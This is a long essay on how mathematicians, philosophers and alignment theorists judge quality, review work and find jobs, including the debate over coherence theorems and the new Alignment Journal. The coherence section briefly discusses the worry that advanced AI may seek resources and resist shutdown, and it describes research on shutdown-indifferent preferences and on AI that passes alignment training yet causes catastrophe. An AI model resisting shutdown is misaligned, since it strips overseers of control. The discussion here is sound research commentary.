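Mathematicians may agree about proofs less than one would expect. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, to rate one short proof on 20 adjectives. The theorem is that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof takes the point and line that are closest together without touching, and shows that if the line had three of the points on it, some other pair would be closer still. It comes from a book that collects supposedly perfect proofs and describes this one as "simply the best".

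About 60% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for beauty. Of the whole group, 51 thought it beautiful, precise and useful, 36 gave it low marks for everything, and the remaining 25 thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise. Neither research area nor career stage predicted which group a person fell into. If a doctorate taught mathematicians a common taste, we would expect professors to agree with each other more than students do, but there was no sign of that.

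In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) found extremely high agreement when 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it. Explanatory value is different from beauty, but asking people to compare proofs probably affects agreement too. Two people may mean different things by "beautiful" or "very accurate" and still put the same proof first. Sa and colleagues raise this possibility in a 2024 study of mathematical beauty, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026).

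Davies and colleagues also used comparisons, collecting 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof and having 29 mathematicians judge pairs of them. When the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, the groups' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.68. For judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16, the correlation was 0.39.

If this is right, a supervisor teaches quality better by comparing two proofs of the same theorem than by grading one. This is easy in mathematics because many theorems have several known proofs. A mentor in alignment theory would struggle to find three serious treatments of the same question.

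### Philosophers who agree on the arithmetic

Philosophers can agree about every step of Newcomb's problem and still disagree about the answer. A very good predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take that box alone or take both.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already either filled both boxes or left one empty, and in each case taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. Everyone accepts these calculations, but philosophers disagree about which should guide the choice.

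David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers this question and 99 others in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they contacted replied. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards the two most popular answers to some of the main questions. The rest chose other answers or were undecided.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|
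| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 80% | Idealism, on which reality is mental: 7% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism: 59% | Yes, and it is incompatible with determinism: 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 39% | Take one box: 31% |

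Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers replied, so the exact figures may be off, but the table would look different if the discipline had settled these questions.

Chalmers had used an earlier round of the survey in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) to argue that philosophers have not converged on answers to the big questions, and so cannot have converged on the truth as a group. Some may well have the right answers, but the group has not recognised them as right. He contrasted this with mathematics and the natural sciences, where people tend to converge on answers to the big questions of the past.

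Chalmers's explanation was that a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else, so philosophers who don't want to accept the conclusion can reject that premise. He granted that philosophers make other kinds of progress. They discover which views are consistent with one another, abandon crude versions of a position, and end up in what he called "sophisticated disagreement".

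One objection is that philosophers do settle questions, but the settled ones become part of physics, psychology or logic, so the survey covers only what is left. This objection has some merit, though Chalmers replied that many of the biggest questions have remained in philosophy.

A supervisor who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can still examine a thesis that defends taking one. The supervisor can ask whether the student has answered the objection that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 whatever was predicted, and a supervisor with the opposite view would ask the same thing. The student learns which objections need an answer and what they would have to accept if they rejected each premise. This requires philosophers to agree, at least roughly, on what makes an argument good.

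### Do philosophers agree on quality?

To study how academics judge one another's work, the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of twelve American panels that award fellowships and grants in the humanities and social sciences (*How Professors Think*, 2009). Historians came closest to having the kind of shared standard that philosophy would need. They disagreed about theory and politics but largely agreed on what careful historical work looks like. Literary scholars were much less confident that they shared any standard.

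Philosophy was a problem case for Lamont's panels. Philosophers tended to believe that only philosophers could properly judge philosophical work, and panellists from other fields often found the proposals obscure or could not see why they mattered. This would happen if philosophers shared a demanding standard that outsiders did not know, or if each philosopher confidently applied a private standard. Because the panels mixed disciplines, they provide little evidence about whether philosophers would rank the same proposals in the same order.

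The first explanation seems likelier, at least among philosophers trained in the same tradition. They routinely examine theses whose conclusions they reject. They also share the test cases described earlier, such as the stopped clock, and any of them would object if a student proposed a new definition of knowledge that ignored it. But some of the apparent agreement may come from students learning to write what their examiners like, and there is little direct evidence.

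Philosophers train students without consensus on conclusions, but they agree well on whether an argument is valid and probably agree fairly well on whether it is any good. Philosophy's example is reassuring for another field only if that field can show similar agreement.

### Must a capable AI maximise utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Many alignment researchers have argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave this way. If they do, they may seek resources and resist shutdown, since both would help them reach almost any goal.

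The argument starts from agents that harm themselves. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. It then has the same apple but three fewer pennies, and a trader can repeat this as long as the pennies last. Philosophers call this a money pump.

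Researchers often said that "coherence theorems" generalise the example by showing that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have chosen. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, has worked at Oxford and at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The post reports what each of the theorems that people had cited states.

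The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
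- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem contains nothing about money pumps or losses. Other theorems on the list do concern an agent that loses by its own standards, but some of these are only about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it identifies the policies that no other policy beats. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, rather than proving it.

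### The egg and the album

An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still violate completeness, as Thornley's post explains. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

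An agent with a gap seems open to a money pump too. It starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. Then it swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, and ends up with something worse than it started with.

But the agent did not have to make the second swap. It could follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg, so it will not accept the egg minus a dollar, and it keeps the album. An agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump of this kind.

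The rule never requires the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the trades and plan ahead. To require this, the rule would have to forbid one option because it was worse than the egg, and leave only another option that was worse still. By transitivity, both options would be worse than the egg, so an agent that foresaw the trades would have kept the egg.

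### The replies

Critics mostly did not challenge this proof. One objected to the definition of a coherence theorem. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser usage, a coherence theorem says that an agent that isn't shooting itself in the foot in some particular sense has some particular kind of consistency, and people have to judge for themselves what counts as doing so. Many theorems fit that usage. Another critic said that the cited theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of arguing for it.

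John Wentworth, who researches natural abstractions, and David Lorell offered one of those other ways in their 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?* To illustrate the general idea, suppose an agent has a gap between eggs and photographs, and will soon receive one of two equally likely offers, either three photographs for an egg or three eggs for a photograph. Because of the gap, it might refuse either offer. But if it commits in advance to accepting whichever one comes, it gains an average of one egg and one photograph. An agent that makes enough commitments like this will act as if it had an exchange rate between the two, which closes the gap.

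This is a good argument, but it depends on the agent caring about averages and being able to commit itself in advance. Thornley objected that conclusions about advanced AI rest on assumptions like these, which a theorem cannot establish.

Rohin Shah had raised a separate objection several years earlier. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. A robot that twitches forever maximises the function that gives 1 to histories containing exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. So even if an advanced AI must maximise *some* utility function, it may not seek resources or anything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that inconsistent agents are still under pressure to change in a worrying direction, because an agent that keeps losing resources through its inconsistencies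 has a reason to get rid of them.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2024) avoids the problem of the twitching robot by considering an agent that cares only about the final state of a small, predictable world. Suppose the agent can reach either the kitchen or the garden from each of two rooms. If it goes to the kitchen from one room and to the garden from the other, it cannot strictly prefer either place, so coherence does rule out some behaviour in this setting. But the result assumes that the agent cares only about the final state, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true of a real AI.

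The dispute matters in practice because, if capable agents can keep their gaps, an engineer might build some in deliberately. Thornley later proposed training AI systems to have a gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they would not use resources to prevent either. Anyone who thinks capable agents tend to close their gaps should expect this to fail.

### Which agreement fails

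Everyone in the dispute accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a computer could check it. They disagree about its relevance, specifically whether the systems they worry about will have complete preferences. Adding a line would satisfy both camps in the case of the logarithm, but adding "assume that preferences are complete" here only makes everyone agree that the theorem is correct, without settling whether it applies to those systems.

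The case is more worrying because it also involved a plain mistake. Thornley says people could have found it by looking up the theorems, yet it went uncorrected for more than a decade. It lasted because it was in the sentence that connected the mathematics to the forecast about AI.

Demski's remark that fit depends on philosophical skill times mathematical skill applies well to checking an argument. If each skill is scored out of ten, someone with a nine and a one gets 9 when the scores are multiplied, while someone with two fives gets 25. A pure mathematician could verify every theorem on Thornley's list and never ask why an AI should satisfy the first axiom. A pure philosopher might doubt the axiom but be unable to tell whether the complete class theorem avoids the objection. If they checked the argument together, each might approve one half and assume that the other had checked whether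 the mathematics and the philosophy fit together.

The forum's readers did not settle the matter either. On LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, which lists the main posts, Yudkowsky's essay defending the idea and Thornley's post attacking it both score 158 in readers' votes. Readers may have agreed that both pieces were good without agreeing on the answer, as philosophers do, or two groups may each have voted for their own side.

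Whether a fellow is encouraged to prove something about utility maximisers may therefore depend on the mentor. A mentor who thinks completeness is harmless will encourage the project, while one who sides with Thornley may call it a theorem about agents that nobody will build. In philosophy, both kinds of supervisor would at least make the student answer the opposing view. Alignment theorists could do the same, and they now share a test case, the egg and the album. Since Thornley's post, anyone who cites a coherence theorem can expect to be asked which one, and where completeness comes from.

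Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment theorists agree on quality, but some current work could help show whether they do. Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mentors a MATS stream on "conceptual" questions, which have no clear right answer to check against but on which people still seem to make progress by argument. The stream aims to measure and improve how well AI models reason about decision theory and theoretical alignment. To score a model's argument about Newcomb's problem, a person has to grade the reasoning without an answer key. If graders who would take one box and graders who would take both gave the same arguments similar marks, a fellow would have some reason to trust a mentor's opinion of a draft.

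## Who checks the work?

Even a mentor who judges drafts well will miss some mistakes, and a student who has learned to think like the mentor will tend to miss the same ones. Nick Katz, a Princeton mathematician, attended Andrew Wiles's lecture course on his proof of Fermat's last theorem and noticed nothing wrong. Katz then became a referee for the proof, a job that took two people a whole summer and involved emailing Wiles questions every day. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw, as Greiffenhagen recounts in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023). Wiles repaired it the following year.

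As a referee, Katz had to say whether he could get from each important step to the next, whereas as a listener he only had to follow the general argument. Students get the same kind of criticism from referees, and the reports also show them how much a competent stranger needs to see before believing a result. If the journal accepts the paper, the student also gets a credential, because people who can't follow the theorem can see that someone else has examined it. The student probably learns more from the criticism, but many authors would not put up with it without the credential.

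### What mathematical referees check

Greiffenhagen, a sociologist, interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers. Interviewees also shared 100 full referee reports, 120 shorter opinions and 50 emails.

Many referees said that they first work out the structure of a paper's argument and then look for the place where the difficulty must be, rather than reading line by line. One opened a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier attempts at the problem that the hard part had to be there. Referees skim steps that look plausible and slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used or when the author suddenly gives less detail. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and found it excellent, but admitted to having simply believed the second part because it seemed very plausible.

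Refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one interviewee had spent six weeks doing nothing else. Most journals therefore use only one referee per paper. Referees seldom find a mistake that destroys the result. Much more often they report a gap, a step they cannot follow. The author can usually fill it with a fuller explanation, but sometimes discovers that the step fails and withdraws the paper. Occasionally the referee was the one confused, as when one wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Even then the author has learned where a reader gets lost, which a supervisor who has discussed the proof every week may no longer be able to see.

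The editors did not think that refereeing guarantees correctness. One said it "adds a bit of certainty", and people find most of the remaining mistakes later, when they try to use a result. One interviewee recalled watching a doctoral student explain a nearly finished thesis at the blackboard and realizing that the result could not be true. The student had checked every computation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

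Interviews show only what editors believe about refereeing. Measuring how many errors referees catch would require planting mistakes in submissions and counting how many the referees found. The sample in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) also leans towards good journals, since 70 of the 111 that the editors discussed were in the top quarter of a standard ranking. Some editors thought that referees at minor journals check almost nothing, although one suspected that they check more because they get fewer requests to referee and have the time.

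Referees check beginners' papers more closely than those of famous mathematicians, because they normally know who wrote a paper and trust authors whose earlier work has held up. One editor said that the system would break down if every paper were checked as closely as a new PhD's. The extra checking is a form of distrust, but it gives the closest reading to the people who can learn most from it. A student who publishes jointly with a well-known supervisor presumably loses some of that benefit.

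Young mathematicians also do much of the detailed refereeing. Since the early 2000s, many top journals have first asked a senior mathematician whether a paper would be important if it were correct. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. The editors look for a referee to check the proofs only if the answer is favourable, and they often choose a recent PhD or a postdoc. That person spends days learning how someone else's argument works and where it might fail, which is good practice for writing their own.

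### How soon does the criticism arrive?

The best-known general philosophy journals accept roughly one submission in twenty, and some accept fewer. Authors typically wait one to six months for a first decision, and sometimes much longer. Editors reject many papers without consulting a referee, often without comments. Philosophers can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, so a student who gets three rejections after four months each has waited a year and may have received only one useful report.

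Mathematicians also wait a long time for publication. Greiffenhagen cites a study that found that mathematics papers appeared in journals, on average, more than a year after they were posted online as preprints, which have not yet been refereed. In physics the gap was under six months. The top mathematics journals have also become harder to get into. One editor said that they used to reject 70% of submissions and now reject 90%.

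An American mathematics student who finishes a first paper at the end of the fourth year may not get the referees' verdict until about the time of graduation, so referees can teach the student very little directly during the doctorate. Most of their influence probably comes through the supervisor, who has received dozens of referee reports and written dozens more. The supervisor can guess which step in a draft a referee will query and tell the student the same week.

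The lack of referees in alignment theory is more serious than the waiting times suggest, because it also affects what mentors can teach. A fellow on a ten-week programme could not have waited for a journal's review anyway. But if the mentor has rarely had to satisfy a hostile stranger, the fellow does not learn from the mentor what such a reader would demand.

### Forums, workshops and conferences

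Alignment theorists have mostly reviewed one another's work in public comments under posts. The main site for this, the AI Alignment Forum, opened in October 2018 to replace an earlier forum for agent foundations. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, its founders wanted established researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to join them. A fellow who posts a draft in week eight can get an expert's objection by that evening, faster than any journal could provide one.

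The fellow may also get no response. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for theoretical and conceptual work on alignment, give this as a reason for starting it. They say that forum feedback is extremely uneven and that only the most popular work reliably gets a deep reading from an expert. An author whose post is ignored cannot tell whether it is wrong, obviously right or merely dull. Popular claims can also go unchecked, as the long survival of the mistake about coherence theorems shows.

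The founders also criticize the more formal alternatives. Workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and do not provide a formal publication. Machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in AI capabilities, and their reviewers come from a limited pool, work in a hurry and have little reason to try hard. Traditional journals cover every relevant discipline but are slow, expensive and conservative, and their referees often do not know the alignment literature or why its problems matter.

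The complaint about conferences has some independent support, which matters because the people making it are starting a rival journal. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), whose papers are presented at a yearly conference, gave up its single annual deadline in October because, it explained, when all the papers arrive at once, editors assign reviewers by availability and not necessarily by expertise. Long proofs may also go partly unread. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference that should suit work like Kosoy's, requires authors to include all their proofs but warns in its *Submission instructions* that reviewers may not read past page 12.

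Philosophy journals have published some of this work. Thornley's paper on the problem of designing an agent that lets people shut it down appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. A referee there can examine the decision theory expertly but may not know whether anyone could train an AI system to have the preferences the paper describes.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal started inviting selected papers in September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open. The journal's home page listed four papers under review that day and none as published.

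One of the four is Dovetail fellow Cifuentes's paper on reconstructing an agent's environment from its choices. It is dated 4 February, and by late October it had one of the two reviewers it needed. Another submission models the fragility of value, a problem Dovetail had suggested to its own applicants. This paper gives conditions under which an AI system could pass an idealised form of alignment training and still cause a catastrophe once it became powerful enough.

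Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and MIT's Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies how AI systems can act on the goals of their users and society. For each paper, a senior editor usually recruits another researcher to run the review. A separate board of seven advises but does not normally handle papers. It includes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI.

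The Journal wants claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or a formal framework would qualify, and so would a conceptual argument, provided that it is "precise enough to be wrong". The Alignment Journal sets three main criteria for acceptance:

- Correctness: proofs and arguments must be sound, and the authors must display each caveat as prominently as it deserves, in the abstract if necessary.
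- Insight: the paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, though it may do so by explaining or combining known results.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

Editors will reject some kinds of paper without review, including surveys without deep synthesis and essays that propose an agenda but contribute little else. They would probably reject most explainers by fellows this way, even though writing them is useful to the fellows. The journal's founders were also wary at first of very speculative philosophy, because even a slight reputation for softness could damage a new journal. The scope now includes moral philosophy, but people still looking for the right concepts, as AFFINE encourages, will have little to submit.

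The Journal is much more welcoming to failure than most journals. It says it would like more negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can state. Most attempts in the field will fail because much of the work is looking for definitions, and beginners who cannot read about those failures will repeat them. But a paper about a failure still has to be the best thing for somebody to read. The fellow who discovers that forty steps of a reversible circuit produce a trillion cases can state why the attempt failed, but specialists would have guessed the reason. To publish, the fellow would need to show that a whole family of approaches fails, which is considerably harder and would make a better project.

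### Reviews that other people can read

Journals usually reduce days of refereeing to a decision to accept or reject, and readers never see the reasons. The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with a second abstract, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The founders first called these reviewer abstracts and now call them review summaries. Authors may withdraw their paper if they cannot accept the wording and the editors cannot find a compromise.

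The founders had already tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in Iliad's series. They asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write 150 to 500 words. Reviewers had to describe a deficiency so that readers could judge it, instead of just calling something weak. The founders had worried about quarrels between authors and reviewers, but there were very few.

In one of the papers, Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would want to rewrite itself to follow some other rule. Such an agent acts on whatever plan would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. The first main theorem is roughly that in certain fair problems, an agent that is confident it will follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A problem is fair if it penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. The second gives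 conditions under which the agent's confidence is justified.

The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained these results and warned that they rest on strong assumptions, such as that copies of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He added that the paper's way of distinguishing copies suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for deciding between them. Anyone hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", since the main contribution is a clearer concept of fairness. A fellow who reads the paper and then this review can see an expert accept the theorems while questioning how far they apply.

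In another abstract, an anonymous reviewer discusses a paper on a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. The reviewer called one of the paper's results a fairly straightforward extension of known work, but useful. Beginners badly need this sort of information because they often cannot tell a hard step from an easy one written in difficult notation.

A learner could use these abstracts as exercises by reading a paper, writing 300 words about its weaknesses and comparing them with the reviewer's. This would give them practice in judging quality without taking a mentor's time. However, the Journal publishes abstracts only for papers it accepts, so fellows will see what reviewers say about good work with flaws, but not why other papers failed. A beginner's first submission is more likely to be rejected.

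### What a review would earn

The Journal also pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. The founders outlined one possible starting scale, which they planned to adjust as they learned how people responded. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and an excellent review would earn double. The reviewer would get another $100 for each week the review came in ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

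| Review | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 pages, one week early | $100 + $400 + $100 | $600 |
| Excellent, 20 pages, two weeks early, with the abstract | 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 | $1,500 |
| Standard, 53 pages, on time | $100 + $1,060 | $1,160 |
| Standard, 12 pages and a 40-page appendix, on time | $100 + $240 | $340 |

If the first review takes ten hours, which mathematicians consider normal, it pays $60 an hour. One of Greiffenhagen's referees spent several months reading a 53-page paper, and nobody would do that for $1,160 alone. The last row is more worrying. Theorists often put their proofs in an appendix, so the scale could pay least for the part that most needs checking. The founders have said they may count an "effective" page length in such cases.

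The founders think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, so review would add 1.5% to 6%. The ODYSSEY trial was cheaper, at about $850 per paper. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards, so the founders suggest paying reviewers for their whole exchange with authors. They could not tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the conference deadlines. They had not yet paid anyone when they described the trial.

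Some reviewers cannot accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas. The Journal intends to let them direct the money to a charity, which is a weaker incentive. In mathematics, people early in their careers do much of the careful checking, so losing foreign students as reviewers would be a real problem.

### Can a referee certify relevance?

One editor told Greiffenhagen that an author may suggest a close colleague to check a proof, because correctness is almost objective, but that the same colleague should not judge the paper's importance. In alignment theory, the dispute is usually about importance. The choice of reviewers could then decide the outcome, since two who think that capable agents will have complete preferences may both praise a theorem about utility maximisers, while two who agree with Thornley may both call it irrelevant.

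The Journal's third criterion avoids part of the problem, because a paper has to be valuable only to *some* alignment researchers. Reviewers on either side of the dispute about completeness could agree that the theorem follows, that the authors state the assumption openly, and that people who accept it would want to know the result. Acceptance would certify only those three things, but a funder from outside the field might easily think it also certified that some future AI system will satisfy the assumption.

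It is less clear that refereeing would have caught the original mistake about coherence theorems. A referee would only have had to look up the theorems, but referees skim claims that seem plausible, and for years most people in the field found this one plausible. An outsider would have been more likely to check. When a mathematics paper combines methods from two subfields, editors sometimes ask for a referee from each. The Journal could similarly send a paper to one person who can check the proof and another who doubts the premise. The founders want to recruit from neighbouring disciplines, which would help with this. It would also help with the more basic problem that a fellow's mentor, editor and likely reviewers may all know one another well.

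### More papers than anyone can read

Editors of mathematics journals were already complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees" in interviews Greiffenhagen published in 2023. AI has since made papers much quicker to write, and in October 2026 arXiv, where mathematicians and computer scientists post most of their preprints, capped the number each person may submit.

Refereeing cannot easily keep up. If AI added 20,000 papers a month across all subjects, and each received eight hours of checking, the work would take about a thousand people working full time. At that rate, one referee would need more than three years to check OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. Most preprints in other subjects take less time to check than a mathematical proof, and many never reach a journal, but new experts take years to train. Formal proofs in Lean would save referees some of the checking, but they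 would still have to judge whether a result is worth anyone's attention.

AI may also do some of the reviewing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also describe two recent comparisons from medicine with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were by AI, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. A reviewer that is good at finding faults in a clinical study might still miss that a definition of trust leaves out what people care about.

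For a fellow, the main advantage of AI review is speed. The Alignment Journal's founders mention a specialised service that takes about half an hour and charges $30 to $50 per paper. A fellow could have five drafts reviewed within a ten-week programme for $250 at most, and bring the mentor any objections that seemed serious. The reviews would supply some of the outside criticism that used to arrive after a fellow had left, but they would not provide a credential. The Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely while holding them responsible for what they submit. If it commissions AI reports, it will probably withhold them until the reviewers have written their own, so that the reviewers don't all start from the same opinion.

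The flood of papers has not yet reached the Journal. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, expects to be able to reject poor submissions by hand in the short term, whether or not AI wrote them. Authors must first post a preprint on arXiv or a similar server, so in many cases arXiv's moderators will already have done some filtering. On the day the Journal opened to everyone, it had three of the nine reviewers it needed for its four papers.

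## Which jobs reward the work?

A student who spends two years on one hard problem is betting that an employer will later value the result, or the skill it took to get it. In mathematics, that employer has often been another mathematics department, whose members can recognize when one strong theorem is worth more than six weak ones. A student who trusts their judgment can be patient. If the hiring decision were four months away, the same student would do better to write up whatever was nearly finished.

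The prospect of jobs also gives supervisors a reason to put effort into their students. A supervisor whose students get good posts attracts more good students and gains colleagues who may stay in the field for decades. Supervisors also write references to the same departments year after year, so praising a weak student makes their next letter count for less. The incentive weakens when jobs look doubtful. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist on the Alignment Journal's advisory board, stopped taking graduate students. According to Koberda, he worried that a conventional project might prepare a student for a career that will no longer exist in recognisable form.

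### How many graduates get a permanent post?

Most people who finish a doctorate in mathematics or philosophy do not get a permanent research post, so this condition is weaker than it looks. The shares below are for people who earned doctorates at American universities in 2024 and reported their plans. They come from NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* and *Humanities research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex and major field*, the second of which counts philosophy together with religious studies.

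| | Mathematics | Statistics | Philosophy and religious studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who described their plans | 811 | 597 | 547 |
| Had a postdoc | 40.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| Had another job | 27.4% | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| Were still looking | 29.6% | 22.3% | 26.7% |

Of the mathematicians with jobs, 61.7% were going to universities, and 31.4% of those had a tenure-track post, which normally leads to a permanent one. That works out to about 5% of all the mathematics graduates, or 43 people. The same calculation for statistics gives about 10%.

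The 5% figure is too low as a forecast, because mathematicians usually take a postdoc first. If half of the postdocs eventually got a permanent post, which may be optimistic, about a quarter of the graduates would get one. Even before AI, the vast majority of people with mathematics PhDs never became tenured professors, as Koberda and Kontorovich note in *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), an edited conversation between two mathematicians about the future of their profession. Many of the posts also involve more teaching than research. Among mathematics graduates with jobs, 57.1% expected to spend most of their time teaching and 25% to do mainly research and development.

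The figures for philosophy are harder to interpret because they count temporary lectureships as academic jobs. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate*, 163 philosophy and religious studies graduates had academic jobs in the United States, about 30% of those who described their plans. The share whose jobs had any prospect of permanence was lower.

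Mathematicians' job prospects were already getting worse before AI began proving theorems in bulk. The share with a postdoc at graduation fell from 47.5% in NCSES's 2022 table to 43.7% in its 2023 table, and the share still looking for a position rose by about six percentage points between 2022 and 2024. NCSES surveys students as they approach graduation, so some of those still looking will have found a position by the autumn. Among mathematicians and statisticians who took jobs other than postdocs, almost all the growth since 2004 has been outside universities. NCSES counted 256 out of 350 in academic posts in 2004 and 260 out of 675 in 2024.

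### Why students still take the bet

Mathematics students can accept these odds partly because they have good alternatives to academia. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that mathematicians who leave academia have historically had excellent employment prospects. Kontorovich adds that they often earn much more than professors and can choose where to live, though professors tend to say that they failed. A bank that has no use for topology may still want to hire someone with a doctorate in it, but is unlikely to know what ten weeks of agent foundations shows about a person. However, a doctoral student who gives up may have lost years, compared with ten weeks for a fellow.

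Teaching also funds university posts, whether or not anybody wants the research. Students pay to learn mathematics, and the people hired to teach them can spend the rest of the week proving theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that endowments support a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and that universities generally cannot spend that money on anything else.

Kontorovich thinks this arrangement could survive even if AI could solve every mathematical problem without human help, because people who want to learn deep mathematics will mostly want to learn it from other people, so universities will need mathematicians to teach them. Kontorovich's main evidence is how much pupils disliked lessons over Zoom during the pandemic. Koberda is less confident and asks what would happen if an AI became better company than any human teacher. We can't tell from the pandemic, because the pupils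 disliked screens and isolation, and they weren't offered better company than their teachers.

Even if Kontorovich is right, the argument applies only to people who teach. Alignment theory has very few undergraduates, so its jobs mostly depend on a donor, a company or a government wanting the research itself, and any of them can change its mind. In 2024 MIRI, for years the best-known employer in agent foundations, decided to focus on policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. A mathematics department that lost interest in topology would probably keep its topologists, because it would still need people to teach calculus.

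### Who pays an alignment theorist?

Several of the organisations described so far employ theorists or pay for their work.

| Kind of post | Examples | Who pays | Main threat to slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small institute | Alignment Research Center, Dovetail | Donors and public research funders | One grant may cover much of the budget |
| AI company | OpenAI, Anthropic | Investors and customers | Problems with current models are more urgent |
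| Government | UK AISI | Taxpayers | Political priorities change |
| University group | Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT | The university and research grants | A department has to value the topic |
| Personal grant | Funding that the Iliad Fellowship helps to arrange | Philanthropic donors | The money runs out after 6 to 24 months |

Nobody seems to publish a count of these posts for theorists, but the number of people who might want one is a little easier to guess. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, now runs three cohorts a year, and divides its fellows among seven tracks. If every cohort were that large and every track the same size, MATS would train about fifty theorists a year, slightly more than the number of mathematicians who left American universities in 2024 with a tenure-track job. The real number is probably lower, and some fellows will return to a university or move into experimental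 work, but groups as small as Dovetail still could not employ many of them.

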